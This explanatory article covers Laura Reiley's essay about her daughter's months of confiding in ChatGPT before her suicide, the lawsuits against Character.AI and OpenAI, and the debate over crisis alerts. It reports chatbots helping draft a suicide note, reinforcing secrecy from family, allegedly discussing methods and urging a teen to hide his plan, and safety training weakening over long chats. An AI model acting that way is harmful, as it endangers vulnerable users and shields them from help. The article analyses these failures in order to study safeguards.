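# Laura Reiley's Essay on Her Daughter and ChatGPT: The Response and the Debate on Chatbot Crisis Safeguards

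## The essay and the Character.AI cases that preceded it

Laura Reiley is an American journalist whose only child, Sophie Rottenberg, died by suicide on 4 February 2025, aged 29. That July the family discovered that Sophie had spent months confiding in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Reiley described the conversations in an essay, *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life*, which The New York Times published on 18 August 2025. She asked whether a chatbot should alert someone who could intervene when a conversation shows that a user is at risk of suicide.

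ChatGPT is OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, and many people also use it for emotional support. When the essay appeared, a US court was already hearing a case involving a 14-year-old boy and a companion chatbot from Character.AI. Companies design companion chatbots to sustain a social or emotional relationship with the user. Sophie was an adult using a different kind of product, and these differences affect how far any remedy from the earlier cases would have applied to her.

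### Sophie and "Harry"

Sophie was a public health policy analyst in Washington who had left her job in 2024 to travel. When she came back she struggled to find work, and by the autumn she had anxiety and insomnia, then physical symptoms that her doctors had not explained when she died. She had no history of mental illness. She mostly asked ChatGPT for ordinary things, such as recipes, cover letters and names for a puppy. *My daughter used ChatGPT as a therapist, then took her own life* (2025), published in the London newspaper The Times, reports that around October 2024 she took a persona prompt from the forum site Reddit. A persona prompt is text that a user pastes in to make a chatbot play a role, and this one made ChatGPT play a therapist called Harry.

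In early November, by Reiley's account, Sophie told Harry that she was planning to kill herself after Thanksgiving but did not want to because of what it would do to her family. ChatGPT urged her to contact someone straight away. In other replies, it recommended professional support, possibly medication, a list of emergency contacts, and limits on access to anything she might use to harm herself. It also gave a lot of wellness advice, including gratitude lists and breathing exercises. Sophie wrote that she was seeing a human therapist but was not being truthful with her, and that she had told nobody about her suicidal thoughts and did not plan to.

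Reiley later gave the whole log, nearly 1,800 pages, to the broadcaster NPR. NPR's August 2026 report, which appeared on MPR News as *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, adds that ChatGPT had recommended 988, the US call-or-text Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, though nobody knows whether Sophie used it. The report also says that ChatGPT twice refused to write her suicide note before complying with her third request.

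Accounts differ on how much of Sophie's suicide note ChatGPT wrote. NPR reported that the chatbot wrote it. Reiley's essay says that Sophie asked for help improving a note, and The Times quotes Reiley saying that Sophie supplied her own thoughts and asked for a version that would hurt her parents less. In all of these accounts, ChatGPT helped with the text, and Reiley thought the result did not sound like her daughter.

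The accounts differ more seriously on what the persona prompt forbade. The Times reports that it told ChatGPT not to refer the user to outside medical professionals. A Scripps News story on the television station WKBW (2025) says it also ruled out outside resources and demanded privacy, and that ChatGPT appears to have respected the instruction. In RNZ's *The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note*, Reiley paraphrases the prompt and mentions only the demand for confidentiality. The Scripps claim about compliance can't be right as it stands, because both the essay and the NPR report quote replies that told Sophie to seek professional help. She received this advice, the most common safeguard, but either did not act on it or did not act on it enough.

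Sophie's parents knew from December 2024 that she was considering suicide, contrary to the Scripps story, which says that nobody knew. The Times reports that she phoned them in an acute crisis on 14 December and that they drove to another state to collect her. She then told them that the danger had passed and that she was committed to living.

### Reiley's argument

Reiley writes that in a clinic, suicidal ideation like Sophie's typically interrupts the session and leads to a checklist and a safety plan, a written list of warning signs, coping steps and people to contact. A human therapist might have encouraged inpatient treatment or had Sophie committed involuntarily. ChatGPT suggested a safety plan, but Sophie could ignore it and keep talking. Reiley asks whether a chatbot could withhold further advice until the user has completed a safety plan.

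Reiley has made the legal point more strongly in interviews. She told the podcast host Stephanie Hepburn in *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter's ChatGPT Log* that a therapist who heard Sophie's statement would have been "ethically and in many cases, legally obliged to escalate". Dan Gerl, a lawyer quoted by WKBW, went further and said that the law requires counselors, as mandatory reporters, to report a patient who talks of self-harm.

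That is too strong as a general statement of US law. Strictly speaking, mandatory reporting laws require professionals to report suspected abuse, chiefly of children. For a suicidal adult, the relevant concept is the duty to protect, which is a clinician's legal or ethical duty to act when a patient is in serious danger, sometimes by breaking confidentiality. Its requirements vary by state. The federal HIPAA privacy rule permits, but does not require, a clinician to warn someone who can avert a serious and imminent threat. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the California Court of Appeal held that a psychiatrist had no duty to warn the parents of a suicidal outpatient, but it left room for a malpractice claim over the care itself. Florida courts give heavy weight to custody. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a federal judge in the Middle District of Florida collected authorities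 that base a hospital's duty on the patient's confinement and the hospital's ability to supervise and restrain her.

A therapist who knew what Sophie's ChatGPT log contained would have had to assess the risk and respond with reasonable care. In many states the therapist could have called Sophie's parents, but it is much less clear that the therapist would have been required to.

A therapist's response would also depend on what Sophie had disclosed. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide, with or without a plan or intent. A plan adds particulars such as a time or a means, and intent is the resolve to act. Reiley draws a similar distinction. She says many depressed people wish they were dead, but thinks a therapist should be obliged to escalate when a patient names a day. Sophie's November message named a time and called it a plan. Her intent is less clear, because she said in the same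 sentence that she did not want to do it, and a clinician would ask about that. An alert triggered by any mention of suicide would cover far more people than one triggered only by a plan, but both would have covered Sophie.

None of these duties could help while Sophie's therapist did not know what she was confiding to the chatbot. Reiley suspects that Sophie kept quiet because she feared hospitalization, and that a chatbot felt safer because confiding in it had fewer consequences. Reiley told Hepburn that many people use chatbots because the software "does not have the power to rat them out". She raises this point even though it is the most awkward one for her own proposal, since some users in Sophie's state of mind will stop confiding in chatbots if the chatbots start alerting people.

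Reiley also complains that chatbots tend to go along with the user, leaving in place false beliefs that a friend or therapist would challenge. She says Sophie believed that she had been given everything and had ruined it, and that people were disappointed in her. In the RNZ interview, Reiley recalls messages in which Sophie listed a loving family, good friends, financial security and good health, and then said she would take her own life anyway. A therapist would have stopped there and asked what seemed so broken, but ChatGPT did not. In the published replies, ChatGPT mostly sympathizes and then offers tips, so they are evidence that it failed to probe rather than that it actively encouraged her. Clinicians who later commented on the log made related criticisms.

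Finally, Reiley writes about concealment, saying that ChatGPT helped Sophie "build a black box" around her distress.

In January 2025, Sophie was living with her parents, who asked her to write a list of things she would do for herself each day. She gave them a thoughtful list, which reassured them. The chat log later showed that ChatGPT had generated it, The Times reports.

Reiley has become more confident that Sophie would have talked to people more without the chatbot. In 2025 she told Scripps News that this is something "we won't and can't know", but by August 2026 she was telling NPR that there would likely have been more spillover into Sophie's real relationships and that Sophie might be alive. Neither the log nor Sophie's disclosure to her parents in December settles the question. She was able to tell them while she was using ChatGPT, but she then persuaded them that the worst was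 over. An alert in early November would have reached them about five weeks sooner, and one in January might have shown them that the crisis had not passed.

Reiley writes that "Harry didn't kill Sophie," and she grants that the chatbot said many of the right things. She told The Times that she did not blame AI for the death, but that a product is faulty if it potentially harms vulnerable people. She and her husband, Jonathan Rottenberg, a psychologist who studies depression, chose not to sue.

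### The Character.AI lawsuits

By then, a federal judge had allowed another mother, Megan Garcia, to proceed with a faulty-product claim against the chatbot company Character.AI. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 at the age of 14. Character.AI, founded in 2021 by the former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, lets users talk to fictional or custom characters. Garcia sued the company, both founders and Google on 22 October 2024, according to Law360's docket for *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. She alleged that Sewell became addicted to the app, formed a romantic attachment to a character based on *Game of Thrones*, and withdrew from his family and school. His parents took him to a therapist who, according to the complaint, did not know about the app and blamed social media for his troubles.

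The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the First Amendment protects chatbot output as speech, Futurism reported. Judge Anne Conway denied most of that request in an order filed on 21 May 2025. A judge at this stage takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, so Conway did not decide whether the app caused Sewell's death.

Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that point that the app's output was speech, because the defendants had compared the app to video games and social media without explaining what made its words expressive. The free-speech group FIRE calls this analysis cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Conway also treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims arose from design defects, such as missing age checks, rather than from the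 ideas in the conversations.

Conway's reasoning on duty is closest to Reiley's question. Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of Sewell, and Conway found no authority for basing a duty on the company's control over its chatbot. She found a duty under another Florida rule, which requires someone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it to lessen the risk or see that sufficient precautions are taken. That rule would apply equally to adults and children, but it does not specify the precautions, and a company could argue that a crisis line number is enough.

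Other parts of Garcia's case were less applicable to Sophie's. Her failure-to-warn claim relied on her statement that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers, which the parents of a 29-year-old could hardly say. One negligence claim relied on a Florida statute protecting children under 16. Garcia also alleged that Character.AI recommended characters posing as mental health professionals, but Sophie brought Harry to ChatGPT herself. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

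Other families also sued, including one whose case involved a chatbot that allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to self-harm and suggested that murdering his parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). On 7 January 2026, court filings revealed a settlement in principle covering Garcia's suit and four others (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The cases came from Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas (AFP, *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*, 2026). The parties disclosed no terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or seek to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked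 to teen suicide*, 2026). No jury had heard the evidence, so Conway's order ruled only on Garcia's allegations.

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats and introduce age verification. Lawyers for the families told Fortune they worried about how the company would carry this out and how a sudden cutoff would affect teenagers who had become emotionally dependent on the characters. The ban would not have covered a user of Sophie's age. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that in 2026 Character.AI also outlined measures to direct users who express suicidal thoughts to support. Those measures could help an adult, but they are again a form of advice.

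On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owed more than $50 million and also cited high development costs, so the lawsuits were probably not the only cause. According to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it sought to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as bankruptcy law allows.

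Those assets included people's conversations. Forty-two attorneys general opposed the sale, which then included chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). In a court filing, a coalition of the attorneys general cited a test in which a therapist character promised that anything the user shared would stay between the two of them (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*).

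The auction took place at the start of December. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a license to some of the intellectual property and certain company claims for $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI says that the buyer will not receive any accounts or data of under-18s. If the court approves the sale at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December 2026, the buyer will receive adults' accounts and chat histories.

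## How clinicians and commentators answered Reiley's question

Stacey Freedenthal, a clinical social worker at the University of Denver who specializes in helping suicidal people, answered Reiley eight days after the essay appeared. In *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (2025), a post on her website Speaking of Suicide, she wrote that it was unfair to blame ChatGPT for Sophie's secrecy. Freedenthal had hidden her own suicidal thoughts from her parents at 25, long before ChatGPT existed. She argued that people have always confided secrets to diaries and unsent letters, and that AI is just a newer place to do so.

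She called whether ChatGPT should notify someone a tough question and gave no final answer. But she predicted that if it started alerting the police, hotline staff or anyone else, "far fewer suicidal people will confide in it." She would rather people talk to a chatbot than to nobody, as long as it gives healthy replies and never encourages or assists suicide. ChatGPT did not fully meet that condition with Sophie, because it helped with her suicide note.

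### How often people hide suicidal thoughts

Freedenthal's argument rests on three figures. The first is that two-thirds of people who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in the week before. The review behind this figure, *How Common is Recent Denial of Suicidal Ideation* (Obegi, 2021), covered 22 papers and put the share at about half, over the previous week or month. Freedenthal says she used a higher number because the review did not weight studies by size. Her number probably comes from a re-analysis, *Rates of denying suicide ideation proximate to death by suicide* (Berman, 2022). Both numbers presumably cover only people who had been asked about suicidal thoughts.

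Her second figure is that 39% of young Australians with suicidal thoughts had not told their therapist. McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues (2022), in *Non-disclosing youth*, surveyed 513 people aged 16 to 25 who had seen a mental health professional in the past year. They recruited participants through Facebook advertisements. The sample was Australian with a median age of 17, while Reiley's daughter was a 29-year-old American.

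The third figure, 48% of American adults, matches a survey by Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues (2025, *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians*). They asked adults in 12 countries who had ever had suicidal thoughts whether they had ever concealed them from a doctor or clinician. In the United States, 48.2% said they had, compared with 7.2% in Taiwan. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2019, *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*) found a lower US figure, 37% to 38%, in two online samples. Both surveys count people who hid a passing thought once, years ago, so neither measures how many people are hiding a current plan.

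Freedenthal is right that concealment was common before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Levy and colleagues ran their surveys in 2015, and McGillivray and colleagues ran theirs in 2020.

Decent evidence also supports her prediction about alerts. For *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018), researchers asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent feared practical consequences, above all involuntary hospitalization, and nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were reduced or controlled. Among the Australians, the most common reason was fear that what they disclosed would not stay confidential. In a study described in *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (Psychiatric News, 2021), nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a telephone interview less than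 a day later. People seem to tell software things they won't tell a person, and an alert would remove part of their reason for doing so.

None of this refutes Reiley's narrower claim that without ChatGPT, the people around Sophie would have learned more about her distress. People who hide suicidal thoughts from a therapist often tell someone else. Of the 191 Australians who had not told their clinician, 111 had told another person. A chatbot that is always available could plausibly make people less likely to do so, but surveys from before ChatGPT can't show whether it does.

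To find out, researchers could follow people with suicidal thoughts for several months and record whom they tell. Comparing chatbot users with non-users would be a weak test, because lonelier people may use chatbots more. A better test would be a randomized trial in which one group's chatbot keeps asking why the user has told nobody and helps draft a message to a friend, while the other group's chatbot gives its usual replies.

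Freedenthal's prediction is easier to check. A company could introduce alerts in one country first and see whether users there mentioned suicidal plans less often afterwards. A survey could show whether they had told other people instead or told no one. Freedenthal suspects that people disclose more to chatbots than to humans, but her second post, *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), lists this as an open question.

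### Bringing a trained person into the conversation

Reiley told Hepburn that she did not know the answer, and that she hoped an explicit suicidal plan would one day trigger some different mode in the chatbot, "whether that's outside help or whatever that looks like."

In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, an interview with the psychiatrist Allen Frances (2025), Ursula Whiteside described what such a mode might do. Whiteside is a clinical psychologist who runs the suicide prevention nonprofit Now Matters Now. She said a chatbot should refuse to play a therapist, tell the user that it is a machine, ask who in their life they could talk to, and then judge how urgent the situation is. If the user is in an acute crisis, it should offer to connect them to 988 and suggest ways to lower their distress while they are on the line. The more distressed the user, the more firmly it should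 steer them toward other people. Whiteside also wants chatbot companies to help fund crisis services, so that trained staff are ready to take direct handoffs.

She does not want the chatbot to call the police. Her coalition of clinicians, researchers and people with lived experience wrote to OpenAI and other companies urging them to avoid "carceral responses", meaning police involvement and forced confinement. Her approach addresses much of Freedenthal's worry because the user can see the handoff coming and decline it, though Sophie could have declined it too.

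The refusal to play a therapist would have applied to Sophie as soon as she pasted in the Harry prompt. Her urgency is harder to judge. Whiteside contrasts a person who plans to act today with one whose thoughts come and go, but Sophie fit neither description in early November, since she had a plan for some weeks later. Whiteside's coalition stresses that most suicidal crises are brief. Help getting through the next ten minutes fits the night of 14 December well, but Sophie also needed help that would last for weeks.

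Whiteside read Sophie's log for NPR, and most of what she found missing concerned the conversation itself rather than alerts. According to MPR News, she said the chatbot responded to Sophie's requests and not necessarily to her state of mind. When Sophie asked for a morning routine, ChatGPT gave her one. Whiteside would have started with the suicidal thoughts, asking when the first one came that morning and what had happened just before, because the answers show what triggers them. She also saw shame in the log that ChatGPT neither recognized nor questioned.

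Whiteside said Sophie's secrecy toward her therapist "really warranted an exploration of why." ChatGPT advised her to seek support but gave her little help doing so. It could have told her that many people have felt unable to tell anyone and then found someone they trusted, and it could have helped her work out what to say to her therapist or parents. A better chatbot could do all this without breaching privacy. It is impossible to know from the log whether this would have changed Sophie's mind.

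Reiley criticizes ChatGPT for never carrying out a risk assessment, a set of structured questions to gauge how likely a person is to attempt suicide. Joseph Obegi, the psychologist who wrote the review of denial rates, thinks clinicians turn to risk assessment too quickly. He told Psychiatric News that they should first ask what is causing the person so much pain. A chatbot that answered every mention of suicide with a checklist might repeat a mistake that already makes patients stop talking openly.

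Other specialists want a person to join the chat. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, suggested to NPR that a trained human could "jump into the conversation". In her December post, Freedenthal proposed that AI companies hire permanent teams of mental health professionals to take over conversations with people who intend to attempt suicide soon. She thinks OpenAI, then valued at $500 billion, could easily afford the salaries.

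Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, gives a reason to doubt that companies will do this unprompted. She told NPR that the business model of general-purpose chatbots is to keep people engaged as long as possible, which is why chatbots flatter users and rarely push back. Handing a user to a hotline ends the session. Frances argues more bluntly that a safe product would be less attractive and much less profitable. Neither argument shows how much these incentives shaped ChatGPT's replies to Sophie. Wright also acknowledges that something free and always available appeals to people who feel they are a burden.

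### Treating chatbots like clinicians

Annika Schoene, a research scientist at Northeastern University, sees a double standard. She told MedCity News, for *Faceless Advice, Real Consequences*, that the law requires healthcare providers to act when a patient expresses suicidal thoughts, typically by sending them to inpatient treatment, but places no such obligation on chatbots. Like the lawyer Dan Gerl, she overstates clinicians' duty to protect, though they do have a legal duty that chatbots lack.

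But clinicians also owe their patients confidentiality, and they explain its limits before treatment starts. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a forensic psychiatry journal, describes how therapists get informed consent by outlining when they must break confidentiality, including for suicidal intent. Chatbot users get no such explanation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in July 2025 that the law does not protect the confidentiality of ChatGPT conversations. A company that copied only the duty to report would give users the part of therapy they fear most without the protections that make it tolerable. At a minimum, it would have to tell users about alerts before they confided anything. Some would then say less, as Freedenthal expects.

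A mass shooting in Canada revived calls for a duty to report. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and six people at a school before dying by suicide, according to DW. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI said that it had detected, reviewed and banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, but had not seen "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for telling the police. By late September, British Columbia's attorney general had asked for a change to the Criminal Code, as The Canadian Press reported in *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026), and Prime Minister Mark Carney had said that Parliament would address AI safety that fall (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). The case for overriding a user's privacy is stronger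 here than in the situation Reiley wrote about, because a potential victim of violence has not chosen the risk and usually doesn't know about it. With suicide, an alert might scare away the person in danger. The law professor Sophie Nunnelley (2026), in *The urgent need for AI mental health regulation after Tumbler Ridge*, quotes OpenAI's threshold as covering a risk of serious physical harm "to others", so it would not have applied to Sophie Rottenberg.

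### The case for less liability

Jess Miers, who teaches law at the University of Akron, and Ray Yeh, a law student there, reject mandatory reporting in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*. They argue that if companies are liable for any conversation later linked to a suicide, they will protect themselves by pushing 988 at the first sign of distress or by cutting the user off. Either response can deepen shame and teach people to keep quiet. Miers and Yeh say this has already happened on social media, where legal pressure led the big services to restrict discussion of suicide and drove it to places with less oversight. They also suggest that lawmakers consider a liability shield for chatbot companies, similar to Section 230, the US law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

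The studies they cite support their case less than they suggest. In a survey of more than 1,000 users of the chatbot Replika, 30 said it had helped them avoid suicide. Freedenthal's figure of 3% almost certainly comes from this study, and she adds that those users mentioned suicide without being asked about it. That makes their accounts more credible, and the true number could be higher. But the survey had no comparison group and could not include anyone who had died. Miers and Yeh also call Replika general-purpose, although most users in the study described it as a friend or confidant, which makes it closer to a companion chatbot than to ChatGPT.

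They also cite a study of 12- to 21-year-olds, in which 13% had used chatbots for mental health advice and more than 92% of those users found it helpful. Brown University School of Public Health (2025), where one of the researchers works, reports that the share who had used chatbots this way was over 20% among those aged 18 to 21. The question was about mental health advice in general, and someone can find advice helpful and still be in danger.

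Two other studies support the opposing side at least as much. One, from UCLA, found that language models can detect distress associated with suicide that existing methods often miss. The other concluded that the most promising approach may be for AI to flag risk in real time and for trained humans to step in. Wilcox wants roughly this, and a company that built such a system would have most of what it needs to send alerts.

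As Miers and Yeh describe them, none of the four studies measured how liability affects chatbots. That part of the argument is a prediction based on social media, and there is some evidence against it. Freedenthal attributes OpenAI's recent safety changes to deaths and lawsuits, which suggests that legal pressure can also make companies improve their products.

Sophie's case supports half of Miers and Yeh's argument. ChatGPT recommended 988, and it made no apparent difference. But she also had months of the open-ended, sympathetic conversation they want to protect, and she still died by suicide.

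Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* makes the related point that experts often can't predict suicide, even in their own patients. The psychiatrist Igor Galynker lost three patients to suicide in almost 40 years, and none had told him of their intentions. This is a good reason to be cautious about blaming a chatbot for a death, but Sophie did tell ChatGPT, so it is a weaker reason for doing nothing after a disclosure.

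### How many alerts would be wrong

Any alert system has to pick out a small fraction of a huge number of users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Using NPR's figure of 900 million weekly users, that is 1.35 million people a week.

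A hypothetical detector that catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would make about 1.2 million correct flags. It would also wrongly flag about 9.0 million of the nearly 899 million other people, so only about 12% of its flags would be correct. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing detection to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

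A company could raise the threshold so that the detector flags only the clearest statements. Suppose it then catches 60% of the people showing signs and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. The company could also have staff read each flagged conversation before sending an alert. Suppose they keep 90% of the correct flags and discard 90% of the false ones. All these rates are invented for illustration.

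| Hypothetical system | Correct alerts per week | False alerts per week | Share correct | People missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic detector | 1.2 million | 9.0 million | 12% | 0.14 million |
| Basic detector with human review | 1.1 million | 0.9 million | 55% | 0.26 million |
| Higher threshold | 0.81 million | 0.45 million | 64% | 0.54 million |
| Higher threshold with human review | 0.73 million | 0.04 million | 94% | 0.62 million |

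Only 6% of the last system's alerts are wrong, but it misses nearly half of the people it is meant to find. At five minutes per conversation, reviewing every flag from the basic detector would take about 21,000 full-time staff, compared with about 2,600 at the higher threshold. Strangers would also read millions of private conversations, most of them from people who were never at risk.

Reviewers would disagree with each other too. When OpenAI had clinicians rate ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time, and there is little reason to expect that judging a user's level of danger would be easier. The 0.15% estimate is also uncertain. OpenAI warns that the figure may change significantly, and that small differences in how the company measures such rare conversations can have a large effect on it.

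A "correct" alert in this example means only that the person showed signs of planning or intent, and most people who do will not die by suicide. Freedenthal puts the number of suicides worldwide in 2023 at about 720,000, which is roughly 14,000 a week. Even if all of those people had shown explicit signs to ChatGPT that week, they would make up about 1% of the 1.35 million. The other 99% were not necessarily safe, because attempts are far more common than deaths. A meta-analysis of 70 studies, described in PsyBlog's *This Suicide Warning Sign Is A Myth* (2023), found that 1.7% of people with suicidal thoughts went on to die by suicide, and that 80% of people outside psychiatric care who died by suicide had denied such thoughts to a doctor. A chatbot company may therefore have information that no clinician has, but that information is still a poor guide to who will die.

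False alerts matter less if they only bring a trained counselor into the chat. An unnecessary offer of help is a small annoyance, but an unnecessary call to someone's parents or the police can do real harm, including making that person less willing to confide again. A company could reasonably set a low threshold for offering a counselor and a much higher one for contacting anyone else.

Sophie's message in early November would probably have met a high threshold that required an explicit plan with a stated time, but it might well not have met one that required imminent danger, because Thanksgiving was still weeks away.

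## The Raine lawsuit and OpenAI's changes, August 2025 to December 2026

OpenAI said in Reiley's essay that it was developing automated tools to detect users in mental or emotional distress and respond to them better. It had promised such tools on 4 August 2025, two weeks before the essay appeared, and Fortune (2025) reported much the same answer on 26 August. Reiley had also asked what should happen after distress is detected, which someone still has to decide.

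### The Raines' allegations

Also on 26 August, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. Their son Adam had died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16, after months of talking to ChatGPT. They brought seven claims. Four allege defective design and failure to warn, because the Raines argued each under both strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, and negligence, which does. The other three are a claim under California's unfair competition law, a wrongful death claim for the family's own loss, and a survival action, which pursues claims Adam could have brought himself.

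The Raines allege that OpenAI had all the information it needed to step in. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, which their lawyers at Edelson PC filed later, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age. The Raines say OpenAI never stopped a conversation, although it used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted text.

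If these numbers are right, even a 90% threshold would have given staff 23 chances to look at Adam's account. But the Raines also allege that the last photograph he uploaded, hours before his death, scored 0% for self-harm risk. Judging each message separately would have missed that photograph, but counting flags over several weeks would have given staff reason to act much earlier.

The Raines also blame OpenAI's written rules. Guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, which told ChatGPT to let users feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". The Raines say this dropped a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the 2022 wording they quote is narrower. Some clinicians would also prefer the newer rule. Freedenthal,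 for example, would rather a suicidal person talk to a chatbot than to nobody. The more serious allegation is that OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content in February 2025, eight days after Sophie died.

The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports that the family wants the court to order age verification, parental consent and controls for minors, and an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods. Adults would also have to verify their age, but only the automatic end to conversations would do anything to protect them. The amended complaint also argues that any reasonable system would have alerted "the appropriate authorities", which is close to Reiley's question.

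The Raines accuse ChatGPT of much worse behavior than Reiley does. They allege that it discussed methods with Adam, validated his plans and offered to draft his suicide note. When Adam wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan where someone would find it and stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep it hidden. In the published parts of Sophie's log, ChatGPT recommended professional help and twice refused to write her note before complying. It also went along with Sophie's wish for secrecy, whereas Adam, by his parents' account, hoped someone would notice. A court could accept everything the Raines allege without deciding what OpenAI owes a user who gets mostly sensible advice and doesn't act on it.

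### OpenAI's defense and the coordinated cases

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company argued ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also said he had told the chatbot that his recurring suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. According to a report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI blamed his "misuse" of the product and cited terms of use that prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted selectively from Adam's chats, and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal.

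The misuse argument looks weak. OpenAI says it has trained ChatGPT since early 2023 to respond to people who want to hurt themselves, so it almost certainly foresaw that such people would use it. The 100 referrals are a better defense, but if ChatGPT also gave Adam the help that the Raines allege, pointing him to a hotline would not undo that. The referral defense would probably have been stronger against a suit over Sophie's death.

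Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager. Fortune (2025) reported the plaintiffs' claim that ChatGPT drove people to suicide and harmful delusions even when they had no earlier mental health problems. On 3 February 2026 a judge combined 12 cases, including the Raines', into one proceeding. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The judge also paused all 12 cases until a coordination trial judge took over.

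By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield it from strict product liability. The families could still try to prove negligence. In the Character.AI litigation, Judge Conway treated a chatbot app as a product for some claims, but her federal ruling in Florida does not bind a California state court. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, reports that the families are still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued the company in October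 2026.

One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His father alleges that Mathias told ChatGPT he was having suicidal thoughts and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. By then, OpenAI had announced crisis routing, alerts to parents and a retrained model. The father told reporters that the family had never worried about ChatGPT, and parents without such worries have little reason to set up alerts.

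### Crisis routing and alerts to parents

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published its first detailed response, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). It acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might recommend a hotline at first and then, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own rules. The Raines' lawyers cite test results that OpenAI published with its GPT-5 model. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in what appear to have been single-prompt tests, but 73.5% over several turns.

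In the same post, OpenAI said that human reviewers looked at conversations in which users planned to harm others and could refer cases to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases, "to respect people's privacy". It was also considering a network of licensed therapists whom users could reach through ChatGPT, and an option for users to let ChatGPT contact a chosen person in severe cases.

On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. ChatGPT's existing router, software that chooses a model based on the conversation's context, would make the switch. Reasoning models take longer to work through the context before they reply. In OpenAI's tests, they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder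 to manipulate.

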